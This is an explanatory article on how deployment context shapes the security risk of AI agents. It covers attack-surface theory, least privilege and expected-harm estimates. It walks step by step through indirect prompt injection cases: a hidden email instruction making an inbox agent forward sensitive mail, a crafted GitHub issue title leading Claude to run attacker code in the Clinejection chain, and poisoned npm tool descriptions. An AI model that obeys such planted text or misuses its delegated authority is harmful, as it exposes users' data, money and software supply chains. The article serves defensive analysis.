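# How industry context changes the security risks of AI agents

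## Attack surfaces, AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like read a record, send a payment or run code. Organisations now give agents work that people used to do at a keyboard, such as sorting mail, fixing software and answering customers. The access that agents need to be useful also makes them worth attacking. Someone who can influence the text an agent reads can sometimes influence what it does, and the damage then depends heavily on where the agent is used. An agent that drafts replies for a shop and one that pays a company's suppliers may run on the same model and fail in the same way, but cause very different losses.

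Security engineers had a vocabulary for this kind of exposure long before language models, and most of it still applies.

### The attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to enter it, put data into it, take data out or make it act. The *attack surface* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) places these points on the system's boundary.

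Entry points are the parts of a program that receive data from outside, and exit points are the parts that send data out. A web server's entry points include the functions that answer visitors' requests and those that read its configuration files. A function that writes a log is an exit point. An attacker reaches these functions through channels, which are connections such as network sockets. Stored data is also part of the attack surface, because an attacker who cannot reach a program directly may be able to write to a file that the program later opens.

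The first attack surface measurements compared seven versions of Windows. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, counted opportunities for attack instead of bugs. They listed twenty features that attackers had often used, weighted each using their own expertise, and calculated a total for each version. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface, which fitted its record against the worms of the time. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, describe a similar count on four versions of Linux. They found no systematic way to set the weights, so they treated every feature alike and later developed the formal model to address the problem.

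They model a system as an automaton with inputs, outputs and internal steps, and place it in an environment *E* that consists of an adversary, a store of shared data and the other systems around it. The attack surface in that environment is a triple:

$$\langle M, C, I \rangle$$

*M* is the set of entry and exit points, *C* the set of channels, and *I* the set of untrusted data items, meaning stored data that the adversary can also read or write. *M* includes indirect entry points. If a login page passes a password to an authentication module, the module is also an entry point because outside data reaches it.

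System A has a larger attack surface than a similar system B if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's and at least one contains more. Manadhata and Wing prove that, if the two systems otherwise match, A is open to every potential attack on B and to others. This result is weaker than it sounds because they count any run in which the system takes an input or gives an output as a "potential attack", including ordinary use. It does show that a new version that only adds features also adds opportunities for attack.

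Some points matter more than others, so Manadhata and Wing weight each by the ratio of its damage potential (*dp*) to the attacker's effort (*ef*). Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the resource. Effort is the work of acquiring the access rights to use it. They estimate a function's damage potential from the privilege it runs with, a channel's from its protocol, and a data item's from its type, since a file can carry executable code and an entry in the Windows registry cannot. The measurement is three sums:

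$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{dp(m)}{ef(m)},\ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{dp(c)}{ef(c)},\ \sum_{d \in I} \frac{dp(d)}{ef(d)} \right\rangle$$

Suppose, using invented scores, that full administrator privilege rates 5 for damage, anonymous access rates 1 for effort, and an administrator's login rates 4 for effort. A function with full privilege then adds 5 (5 ÷ 1) to the first sum if anyone can call it, and 1.25 (5 ÷ 4) if only administrators can. The result still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the scores.

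People often use "attack surface" loosely to mean vulnerability, threat or risk. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness, and NIST's definition, which InterPARES Trust quotes, includes weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code. A threat, in NIST's *threat* entry, is a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or person through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access or disclosure. Risk combines potential harm with its likelihood, according to NIST's *risk* entry. An office's public email address, for example, is part of its attack surface. A flaw that lets a message run code on the reader's computer is a vulnerability, a criminal group sending such messages is a threat, and the risk depends on how likely the group is to succeed and what the office would lose. A large surface does not imply many vulnerabilities, as Manadhata and Wing point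 out, but it makes existing ones easier to reach and more damaging.

### What a language model changes

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background material from a database and reason through a plan in writing. The model then generates a tool call, consisting of the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next step. The loop then repeats.

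Markers in the context separate the developer's rules from the user's request and from tool results, but the model processes everything as a single sequence, so text from a web page can imitate text from the user. Wang and colleagues attribute this weakness to missing privilege isolation, meaning that inputs that warrant different levels of trust are processed together and can all influence the output.

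SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database so that it is never interpreted as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in category of "instruction" or "data". It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training can make a model favour the developer's text, and labels can mark a document as outside material, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate instructions from data.

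A chatbot vulnerable to prompt injection may produce a bad answer, but an agent can also use tools to act on that answer. The results from those tools return to the agent's context. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that a compromised tool can therefore supply more malicious text. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. If an attacker's text gets into that memory, the agent may act on it weeks later, after the original message or page is gone.

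Agents also work with delegated authority, the power to act given to them by the person or organisation they work for. An agent usually sends email from somebody's account, and the mail server cannot check whether the owner wanted it sent.

### One malicious email, step by step

Prompt injection, a term coined in 2022, is an attack that plants instructions in the text a model processes. In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the model gives it instructions that override its operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, invoice or web page.

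The Frontier Model Forum illustrates indirect prompt injection with a hypothetical agent that has one tool for reading and searching an office worker's inbox and another for sending mail.

1. The worker asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The request joins the developer's rules in the context.
2. The model generates a call to the reading tool, and the mail system returns the new messages. One is from a stranger. Beneath an ordinary enquiry it contains lines addressed to the agent, perhaps in white type that the worker would never notice, directing it to collect sensitive messages and forward them.
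3. Those lines enter the context with everything else. The model may ignore them and write the summary. If the attack works, the model generates a search of the inbox for the material the stranger wants.
4. The software around the model runs the search, because the call is well formed and the worker's account permits it.
5. The search results enter the context. The model generates a call to the sending tool with the attacker's address as the recipient, and the mail server accepts a message from a legitimate account.
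6. The agent writes the summary. The worker sees what they asked for.

The stranger needed no password and never had access to the agent. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the message is an untrusted data item, the reading tool an entry point and the sending tool an exit point. The attack takes almost no effort, since anyone can write to the address, and its damage potential is whatever the mailbox allows. An ordinary mail program has the same entry and exit points, but its programmers decided in advance which data could reach the sending function. An agent's tool calls depend on the whole context, so text that enters at one point can affect what leaves at any other.

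In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a retailer's chat agent might be able to look up every order but have instructions to discuss only those of the customer it is serving. A customer who gets around that rule can see other people's orders. The same attack on the office agent would gain the worker very little, because the worker can already read and send their own mail. The risk depends on whether the agent has more authority than the person whose words it is processing, as the office agent did when it processed the stranger's words.

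### Confused deputies and least privilege

This mismatch of authority is much older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators let the compiler, which turned customers' code into runnable programs, write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Customers could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

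A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with less privilege tricks into misusing its power. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, with no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer did not have.

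The office agent is much like the compiler, in that the stranger named the recipient and the worker's account supplied the permission. But Hardy's remedy requires a program that can keep its masters' requests separate. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than rely on a complete fix. He suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If an organisation could not tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

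The oldest way to limit the damage is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. An agent that only summarises mail does not need a tool for sending it, and without that tool the attack above fails at the fifth step. If the agent does need to send mail, the Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting it to approved recipients, mail from trusted senders or part of the inbox. Each limit also prevents some of the uses people wanted the agent for.

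Least privilege can't always rule out the dangerous combination, because some tasks require it. An agent that answers enquiries from the public, for example, has to read strangers' messages and send replies. David C passes on a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This rule would have stopped the attack on the office worker, but it would also stop an agent from looking up a private file to answer a legitimate question.

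Software outside the model can enforce a finer distinction. CaMeL, a design described by the Frontier Model Forum, turns the user's request into code in a restricted language. A separate interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before anything runs. With this design, a malicious email may still mislead the model about what the email contains, but it cannot silently take over the agent's commands.

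None of this has made prevention reliable. Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and tested eight defences, none of which was trustworthy, useful and fast all at once. Filters that inspect text were quick but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Controls on the agent's actions enforced firmer limits, but some tripled the running cost and others blocked the agent so early that it could not finish complex tasks. Many real jobs require an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the steps in a configuration file, so a defence that discards all outside instructions breaks those jobs. Published results can also overstate how well a defence works, because most evaluations replay handwritten attacks, while newer attackers search for wording automatically or adapt it to the target.

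### "Deployed" and "industry"

An agent is deployed once an organisation has connected it to live accounts, data or tools and put it to real work. This excludes models that are only on sale and agents running in a laboratory on invented records. The deployer is the organisation that offers the agent to its users, and it is often a different company from the model's developer. The deployer usually chooses the agent's tools and permissions, which determine much of the attack surface.

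Industry means the kind of work the agent does and the records and systems it accesses. An agent that books hospital appointments counts as a healthcare agent even if a software company built it. A coding agent inside a bank has the attack surface of software development, though the bank's regulations may still apply to it.

Manadhata and Wing define a system's attack surface relative to its environment, so the same agent has one attack surface in a closed office and another on a public website. Their measure cannot rank industries because they apply it only to similar systems in the same environment, such as two file servers. A hospital's records agent and a bank's payment agent are not similar in that sense. Manadhata and Wing also estimate only technical damage, such as an attacker gaining administrator privileges, although their framework could include financial losses.

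## The industry features that change an agent's risk

Five features of a deployment strongly affect how much harm an attack on an AI agent does: who can write the content the agent reads, how sensitive and reusable its data is, what actions it can take and whether anyone can reverse them, whose authority it uses, and how soon someone notices an error. Industries differ on all five, although agents within one industry can differ just as much.

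Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a simpler scheme based on three properties of an agent: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. The attack on the office worker's inbox needed all three. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two in one session unless a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them.

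The rule's properties are yes-or-no, so it treats a shop agent that can refund $20 the same as a treasury agent that can wire $2 million. It also doesn't distinguish agents by whose authority they use or how quickly someone would catch a mistake, although Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

### The five features

Only people who can write something an agent reads can try to attack it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by their access. A person chatting with the agent, the owner of a web page it reads and the supplier of one of its tools each have a different kind of access. Who wrote a document matters more than who sent it, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's document. For a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems, Meta suggests filtering everything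 the agent reads by who wrote it.

The data an agent holds can be sensitive, reusable or both. Sensitivity is how much harm disclosure does, and reusability is how long and in how many places a thief can use the data. A bank can cancel a stolen card number within minutes, but a patient cannot replace a diagnosis. A password reveals nothing embarrassing, but it may open a dozen other systems until its owner changes it.

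The actions an agent can take limit the direct damage it can do. How reversible an action is depends on who can undo it, how quickly and at what cost. A software team can restore yesterday's code in minutes, but it cannot recall the passwords that a malicious version sent out overnight.

Most agent actions seem easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers. Only 0.8% of them, still about 8,000 calls, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Anthropic could also examine each call only in isolation, so the figure could miss a series of reversible steps that together produce a result nobody can undo.

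An agent's authority is separate from its capability and its tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades agents from those that only make recommendations to those that plan and act with little or no human intervention. An assistant that waits for approval may run on the same model as an agent that does not. Two agents may also have the same refund tool, but one can refund only the orders of the customer it is talking to, while the other can refund any order the company has taken.

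*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, illustrates the problem. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's own permissions allow the deletion, so it deletes the logs and the organisation loses the evidence they contained.

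Being able to reverse an action helps little if nobody notices the error in time. If a bank can recall a payment only until the evening, a customer who spots the mistake the next morning is too late. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two critical infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to attack their networks as a test. At one, the testers broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved to other systems without the security team flagging them. At the other, the team caught and isolated the first intrusion.

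People may also notice an error well before they can stop it. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. Human oversight may also decrease on difficult work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

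A typical agent in each of four industries has roughly this profile:

| Feature | Software development | Healthcare | Finance | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the agent reads | Strangers, through public code, bug reports and web pages | Patients, other clinics and anyone who sends in a document | Customers, and suppliers who send invoices | Anyone who can open a chat or send a message |
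| Sensitivity and reuse of data | Passwords and keys that open other systems, plus private code | Medical histories that stay sensitive for life | Account details and transaction histories; a bank can replace some of the numbers | Contact details and orders, sometimes identity documents |
| Actions and reversibility | Runs and changes code; a team can restore the code but not recall stolen keys | Changes records and drafts advice; staff can correct a record but not always the care that followed | Moves money; recovery depends on the payment method and the delay | Issues refunds and changes accounts; usually cheap to reverse |
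| Whose authority | A developer's, or that of the system that builds and releases software | A clinician's or the hospital's | The firm's or an account holder's | The company's, for a person whose identity may be uncertain |
| Who notices, and when | Reviewers and automated tests within hours, or users months later | A clinician or patient at the next contact, or nobody | Fraud checks within seconds, or a customer reading a statement | The affected customer, or staff who reconcile the accounts |

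No industry is worst in every row. Customer service is the most open to strangers and its mistakes usually do the least harm, but one careless connection can make them more harmful. In another of the Five Eyes scenarios, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. An attacker compromises a scheduling component from an outside supplier, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked at start-up. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, so a company that assessed only the ticket-sorting agent would have underestimated its exposure.

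### A worked example

To compare agents that differ on several features at once, an organisation can estimate expected harm, the average loss over a period if the same conditions were to repeat many times:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{share not stopped or reversed} \times \text{loss per case}$$

An attempt counts as successful if the agent takes the step the attacker wanted, such as ordering a payment, even if a fraud check then blocks the payment. Who can write to the agent mainly affects the number of attempts. Detection and reversibility affect the share of successful attempts that nobody stops or reverses, while data, actions and authority affect the loss per case. The success rate depends largely on the model and its defences. It may also vary by industry, but holding it at 2% shows how much the other terms matter.

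All the figures in this example are invented, and each row covers one year.

| Agent | Attempts | Successes at 2% | Share not stopped or reversed | Harmful cases | Loss per case | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Coding | 200 | 4 | 50% | 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Hospital | 20 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.2 | No agreed price | 0.2 harmful events |

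The bank's agent faces five times as many attack attempts as the coding agent, but its expected loss is a tenth as large. This is because successful attacks on the coding agent go uncorrected ten times as often, and each one costs five times as much. A buyer who compared only attack success rates would not see this difference. The attack success rate against the bank's agent would have to rise from 2% to 20% for the two expected losses to match.

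The hospital can expect 0.2 harmful events a year, or one every five years. To rank its agent against the others, someone would have to put a dollar value on that event. At $100,000, the hospital's expected harm equals the bank's, and at $1 million it equals the coding agent's. If the event is a serious injury, many people would set the value above $1 million or refuse to set one. The hospital can still compare two designs for its own agent by the number of harmful events it expects from each per year.

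The number of attempts is probably the least stable input. On 30 November 2026 CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, which use language models to automate stages of a cyberattack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports the agency's view that these tools let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes, using the same underlying techniques. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, and that cheap automation now removes the partial protection obscurity gave everyone else. CISA's warning covers network attacks in general and does not measure prompt injection. But if the hospital in the example faced as many attempts as the bank, it could expect 10 harmful events a year instead of 0.2.

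### Correlated attacks and rare losses

Very different patterns of loss can have the same expected harm, because expected harm is an average. Suppose the 200 attempts on the coding agent are independent and each has a 2% chance of success. The team would then see around four successes in most years and almost never more than ten. Now suppose one attacker sends the same text 200 times, with a 2% chance that all the attempts succeed and a 98% chance that none do. In a year when they succeed, 100 of them go unstopped and the company loses $10 million. The expected harm is $200,000 in both cases, but a small company might survive only the first.

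Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. Agents that share a model, a tool or a set of instructions can share a weakness, and an attacker who finds wording that works on one has reason to try it on the rest. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and found that nearly all the systems in them used OpenAI's GPT models, though commercial agents may be more varied than the ones researchers build and test. A burst of successful attacks also changes the other terms in the formula, since a fraud team that can investigate 20 suspicious payments a day may miss most of 500.

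Rare, very large losses cause a different problem, because past records seldom include them. Suppose one in a thousand of the bank's harmful cases costs $50 million instead of $20,000. The average loss per case rises to about $70,000, so the true expected harm is three and a half times the figure in the table. With one harmful case a year, the bank would wait a thousand years on average to see a $50 million loss, so its own data would support the lower figure for decades.

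Organisations can partly correct for both problems by asking what would happen if every copy of an agent failed on the same day, and how much damage an agent's largest possible action would do. Limits on payment size or on the number of actions per hour reduce the worst-case damage, even if they hardly change the average.

### A hospital agent that books appointments

The healthcare column can be misleading for a hospital scheduling agent. An agent that reads patients' messages, sees their contact details and the free slots, and can book, move or cancel appointments does much the same work as an airline's booking agent. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant searches the web, has access to a traveller's private information and makes reservations. Meta would have a person confirm every booking or payment. Patients could do the same for the hospital's agent, because they know which appointments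 they asked for.

Clinical work also scored as riskier than booking in Anthropic's data. The company had Claude rate the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores across groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 and sending meeting reminders scored 1.7, even though the agents sending reminders acted with much more autonomy. A single hospital could easily use agents for both jobs. The scores are Claude's estimates, not measurements of harm.

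The scheduling agent handles more sensitive data than an airline's booking agent, because an appointment at a cancer clinic reveals something about the patient's health. Its errors can also do harm for longer before anyone notices. A passenger whose booking disappears finds out at the airport, but a patient who never receives a date for a scan may assume the wait is normal while the illness gets worse. The scheduling agent therefore scores close to the airline's on who can write to it and what it can do, but closer to a clinical agent on how long an error can go unnoticed.

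Broad permissions can make a scheduling agent riskier than the booking system it resembles. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can access everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. A hospital makes the same mistake if it connects its scheduling agent to full medical records because the connection already exists. If the hospital limits the agent to appointment data and has staff check for missing urgent bookings, it can reasonably treat the agent as a booking system.

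The healthcare label can also cover a third kind of agent, one that works with a hospital's building equipment and might never process a patient's name. The American Hospital Association (2025) advises hospitals to apply official guidance on industrial systems to the equipment that runs their energy supply, ventilation and life-safety systems.

### Agents near industrial equipment

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It includes programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that control a pump, valve or production line. A compromised controller can damage machinery or injure people. A ranking based on privacy could still place an agent in this setting near the bottom, because the agent may hold almost no personal data.

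Official advice is to keep language models away from industrial controls. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, uses the Purdue model, which arranges industrial networks in levels from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Narrower predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, for example to detect early signs of a fault. Language models are typically used at the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies conclude that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology, partly because they can fabricate plausible information.

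An industrial agent has an unusual profile on the five features. Few strangers can write to it directly, although maintenance documents and suppliers' files still come from outside. Its most reusable data is technical. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams, equipment lists and safety information as having lasting value to attackers, who can use them to plan more precise attacks. The agencies also warn that when AI directly influences industrial control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

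Restoring a backup repairs the controller's program but does not undo physical damage, such as a flooded building. Operators can limit the damage by switching to manual control. In 2026, CISA asked providers of essential services to prepare for manual control and to plan how to run safely for weeks or months while cut off from outside networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Duncan Greatwood, head of Xage Security, cautioned that isolation alone would not stop an attacker who was already inside.

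Access to a controller does not guarantee physical damage. *PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents can turn such access into lasting physical effects, notes that a controller may accept a command that changes nothing important. Its normal logic may also overwrite the command moments later. Past attacks such as Stuxnet and Triton show that the danger is real, but an estimate of expected harm should not count every accepted command as an accident.

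The Five Eyes guidance on agents mainly concerns ordinary IT, and for industrial systems it refers readers to CISA's principles. It is still relevant to a factory or water company, because the business network is where a language-model agent is most likely to work. Its main example is an agent that approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers:

1. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
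2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and thereby gains the use of its privileges.
4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off alerts.
5. The logs record a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection.

The agencies call this a confused deputy, the same failure Hardy described in the Tymshare compiler. In this hypothetical example, the borrowed identity both permits the payment and makes the record look normal, so authority and detection fail together. At a water company, the immediate loss would be money. Physical harm would require something more, such as a network route from the purchasing system to the plant or an unchecked order for the wrong safety part.

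Attackers look for routes from a utility's IT network into the operational systems that run its plant. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports an investigation by the security firm Dragos into an intrusion at a utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The attackers used Claude and GPT models to help them hack inside the utility's IT network. Claude identified a system connected to the plant as a potentially critical target, and the attackers tried to find a way through. They failed, and Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised the operational systems. The case shows the value of separating the two networks, but it doesn't test how well a utility's own agent would resist an attack, because the AI was used by the attackers.

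CISA and its partners recommend preserving this separation by having the plant push selected data out to the AI system, which has no persistent connection back into the plant. An agent that reads a malicious document could then give bad advice but could not operate a valve. Where a model does influence equipment, *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) supports a second barrier of fixed checks outside the model, much like those in CaMeL.

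The Five Eyes agencies go further for agents in general, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Many of the jobs in the table of industries would not count as low-risk. An organisation that wants an agent to pay suppliers or read medical records has to either depart from that advice or split the job and leave the riskiest parts to people.

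### Industry as a proxy

These cases support the objection that industry is a poor proxy for the five features, and that agents shouldn't be sorted by it at all. Once someone knows who can write to an agent, what it holds and does, whose authority it uses and who checks it, knowing that it works in healthcare may add nothing. A hospital's scheduling, clinical and ventilation agents differ more from one another than its scheduling agent differs from an airline's. CISA's testers found opposite standards of detection at two organisations that were both labelled "critical infrastructure".

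However, these features tend to occur together within an industry. Firms in the same business often buy the same software, so their agents read similar documents and call similar tools. They also share working habits. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's data. New users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still supervising it, but in a different way. Laws also impose similar duties on every bank or hospital in a country, and CISA and its partners note that each critical infrastructure sector has its own safety procedures.

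Because the five features tend to occur together within an industry, knowing an agent's industry allows a reasonable first guess at them when nobody can inspect the agent closely, as when an insurer sets a first price or a regulator decides where to look. A description of the actual agent should replace that guess as soon as one is available.

Shared technology may be a better guide to the risk of correlated attacks than the industry or the features of a single agent. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, reports that attackers linked to Iran disrupted industrial controllers across several US sectors, which interrupted operations and caused financial losses. Their targets included equipment from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. A water company and a factory that use the same controllers may have more reason to prepare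 for a shared attack than two water companies that use different ones. The same reasoning applies to agents that share a model or a tool supplier, even if they work in different industries.

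## Software development: outside text that can lead to running code

Coding agents write, test and repair software, and much of the text they read while doing so comes from strangers. Developers usually keep a project in a repository, a shared store that records every change, on a site such as GitHub. If the project is open source, anyone can read the code, report a fault by opening an issue, or propose new code in a pull request. Most projects also depend on packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries such as npm.

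These materials often contain instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as steps to reproduce a bug or a command to install a package. Coding agents also usually have a shell, a tool that runs commands on the computer, so one successful injection can be enough to run an attacker's program.

### Where strangers can leave instructions

Issues are the simplest route, because anyone with a free account can open one. Levi's *GitLost* describes a demonstration by the security company Noma in which a crafted issue in an organisation's public repository led GitHub's own agent to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories. The agent had access to those repositories, although the person who posted the issue did not.

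Instructions can also arrive inside the software. Many projects include a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read automatically and treat as directions from the user. Some maintainers who object to AI assistants have put hostile directions in this file. The maintainers of jqwik, a testing library, instead made the library print an instruction to delete tests, and disguised it so that people would not see it. It is unclear whether any agent has followed the instruction, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

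A package can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes a campaign, attributed to North Korean hackers, that used more than 60 packages over seven months. ReversingLabs, the security company that tracked the campaign, found that attackers increasingly design such packages to appeal to coding assistants. In February 2026, a code change that Claude Opus reportedly co-wrote added one of the packages to an automated trading program.

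Outside text can also reach an agent through its tools, because the agent needs a description of each tool in its context before using it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports on at least 19 npm packages that could add a rogue tool server to assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions to collect login keys and cloud passwords from the developer's files. Attackers can therefore target a coding agent through its tools as well as through the content it reads, sometimes with the same download.

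### From a public issue to a published package

Many projects have a build pipeline, a series of automatic jobs that test, assemble and publish the code. GitHub calls each job a workflow and runs it on a temporary machine. Some workflows hold tokens, which work like passwords and let the workflow publish a new version to a registry. Anyone who copies such a token can publish under the project's name.

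Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the agent had a shell, as Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explained on the company's behalf. Adnan Khan, a security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, worked out how a stranger could get from there to Cline's users:

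1. The stranger opens an issue. The workflow copies its title into the agent's prompt.
2. The title contains a false error message and a direction to install a helper package. The agent runs the installation command, which starts the attacker's code. The model has no chance to inspect that code first.
3. The temporary machine has permission only to read the repository and write to issues. However, it shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that publishes a test version of Cline every night.
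4. The attacker's code cannot overwrite files in the cache, so it adds more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes the least recently used files to make room, and the attacker's code puts doctored copies in their place.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC the nightly workflow loads the doctored files, which run and copy its publishing tokens.
6. The nightly tokens can also publish Cline's main releases. Two of the registries tie a token to the publisher, and on npm the nightly and main versions belong to the same package.
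7. The attacker publishes a malicious version, and computers set to update automatically install it.

In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the cache was an untrusted data item. Cline had limited the agent's GitHub permissions, but the agent could still reach the cache through its shell.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and sent several more messages, but the company did not act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Staff deleted the wrong npm token, and npm's management page listed no other active tokens.

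The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token. On 17 February somebody used the npm token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, with an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. The version stayed available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity put downloads at about 4,000, according to The Hacker News (2026).

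The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the rest of the package was unchanged. The intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

Khan's tests confirmed that the injection worked, and the unauthorised release means that somebody had the token, but nobody has shown that the intruder got it through the issue-sorting agent. Khan considers the agent the most obvious way in. He also found failures in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like cache tampering, possibly with a tool he had released himself.

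Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also checks that revoked tokens have stopped working, instead of relying on a management page.

Text from strangers could reach build pipelines without any AI. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a case in which someone sent at least 83 posts containing hidden commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text of a post directly into shell code. The security company Radware found evidence that this had happened in two cases. A careful developer can avoid that error when writing the workflow. But if the workflow uses an agent with shell access, an attack can succeed even without that error, because the text only has to get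 the model to run a harmful command.

### Amazon Q, Nx and the Cursor marketplace

Three other compromises reached developers through tools they already trusted. In July 2025 an attacker added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant for VS Code. AWS acknowledged in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a GitHub token in the assistant's build configuration had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to change the public code, and version 1.84.0 automatically included the change. The planted commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025).

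The malicious version passed through AWS's release process, and only the attacker's syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. The company replaced the token and released version 1.85.0.

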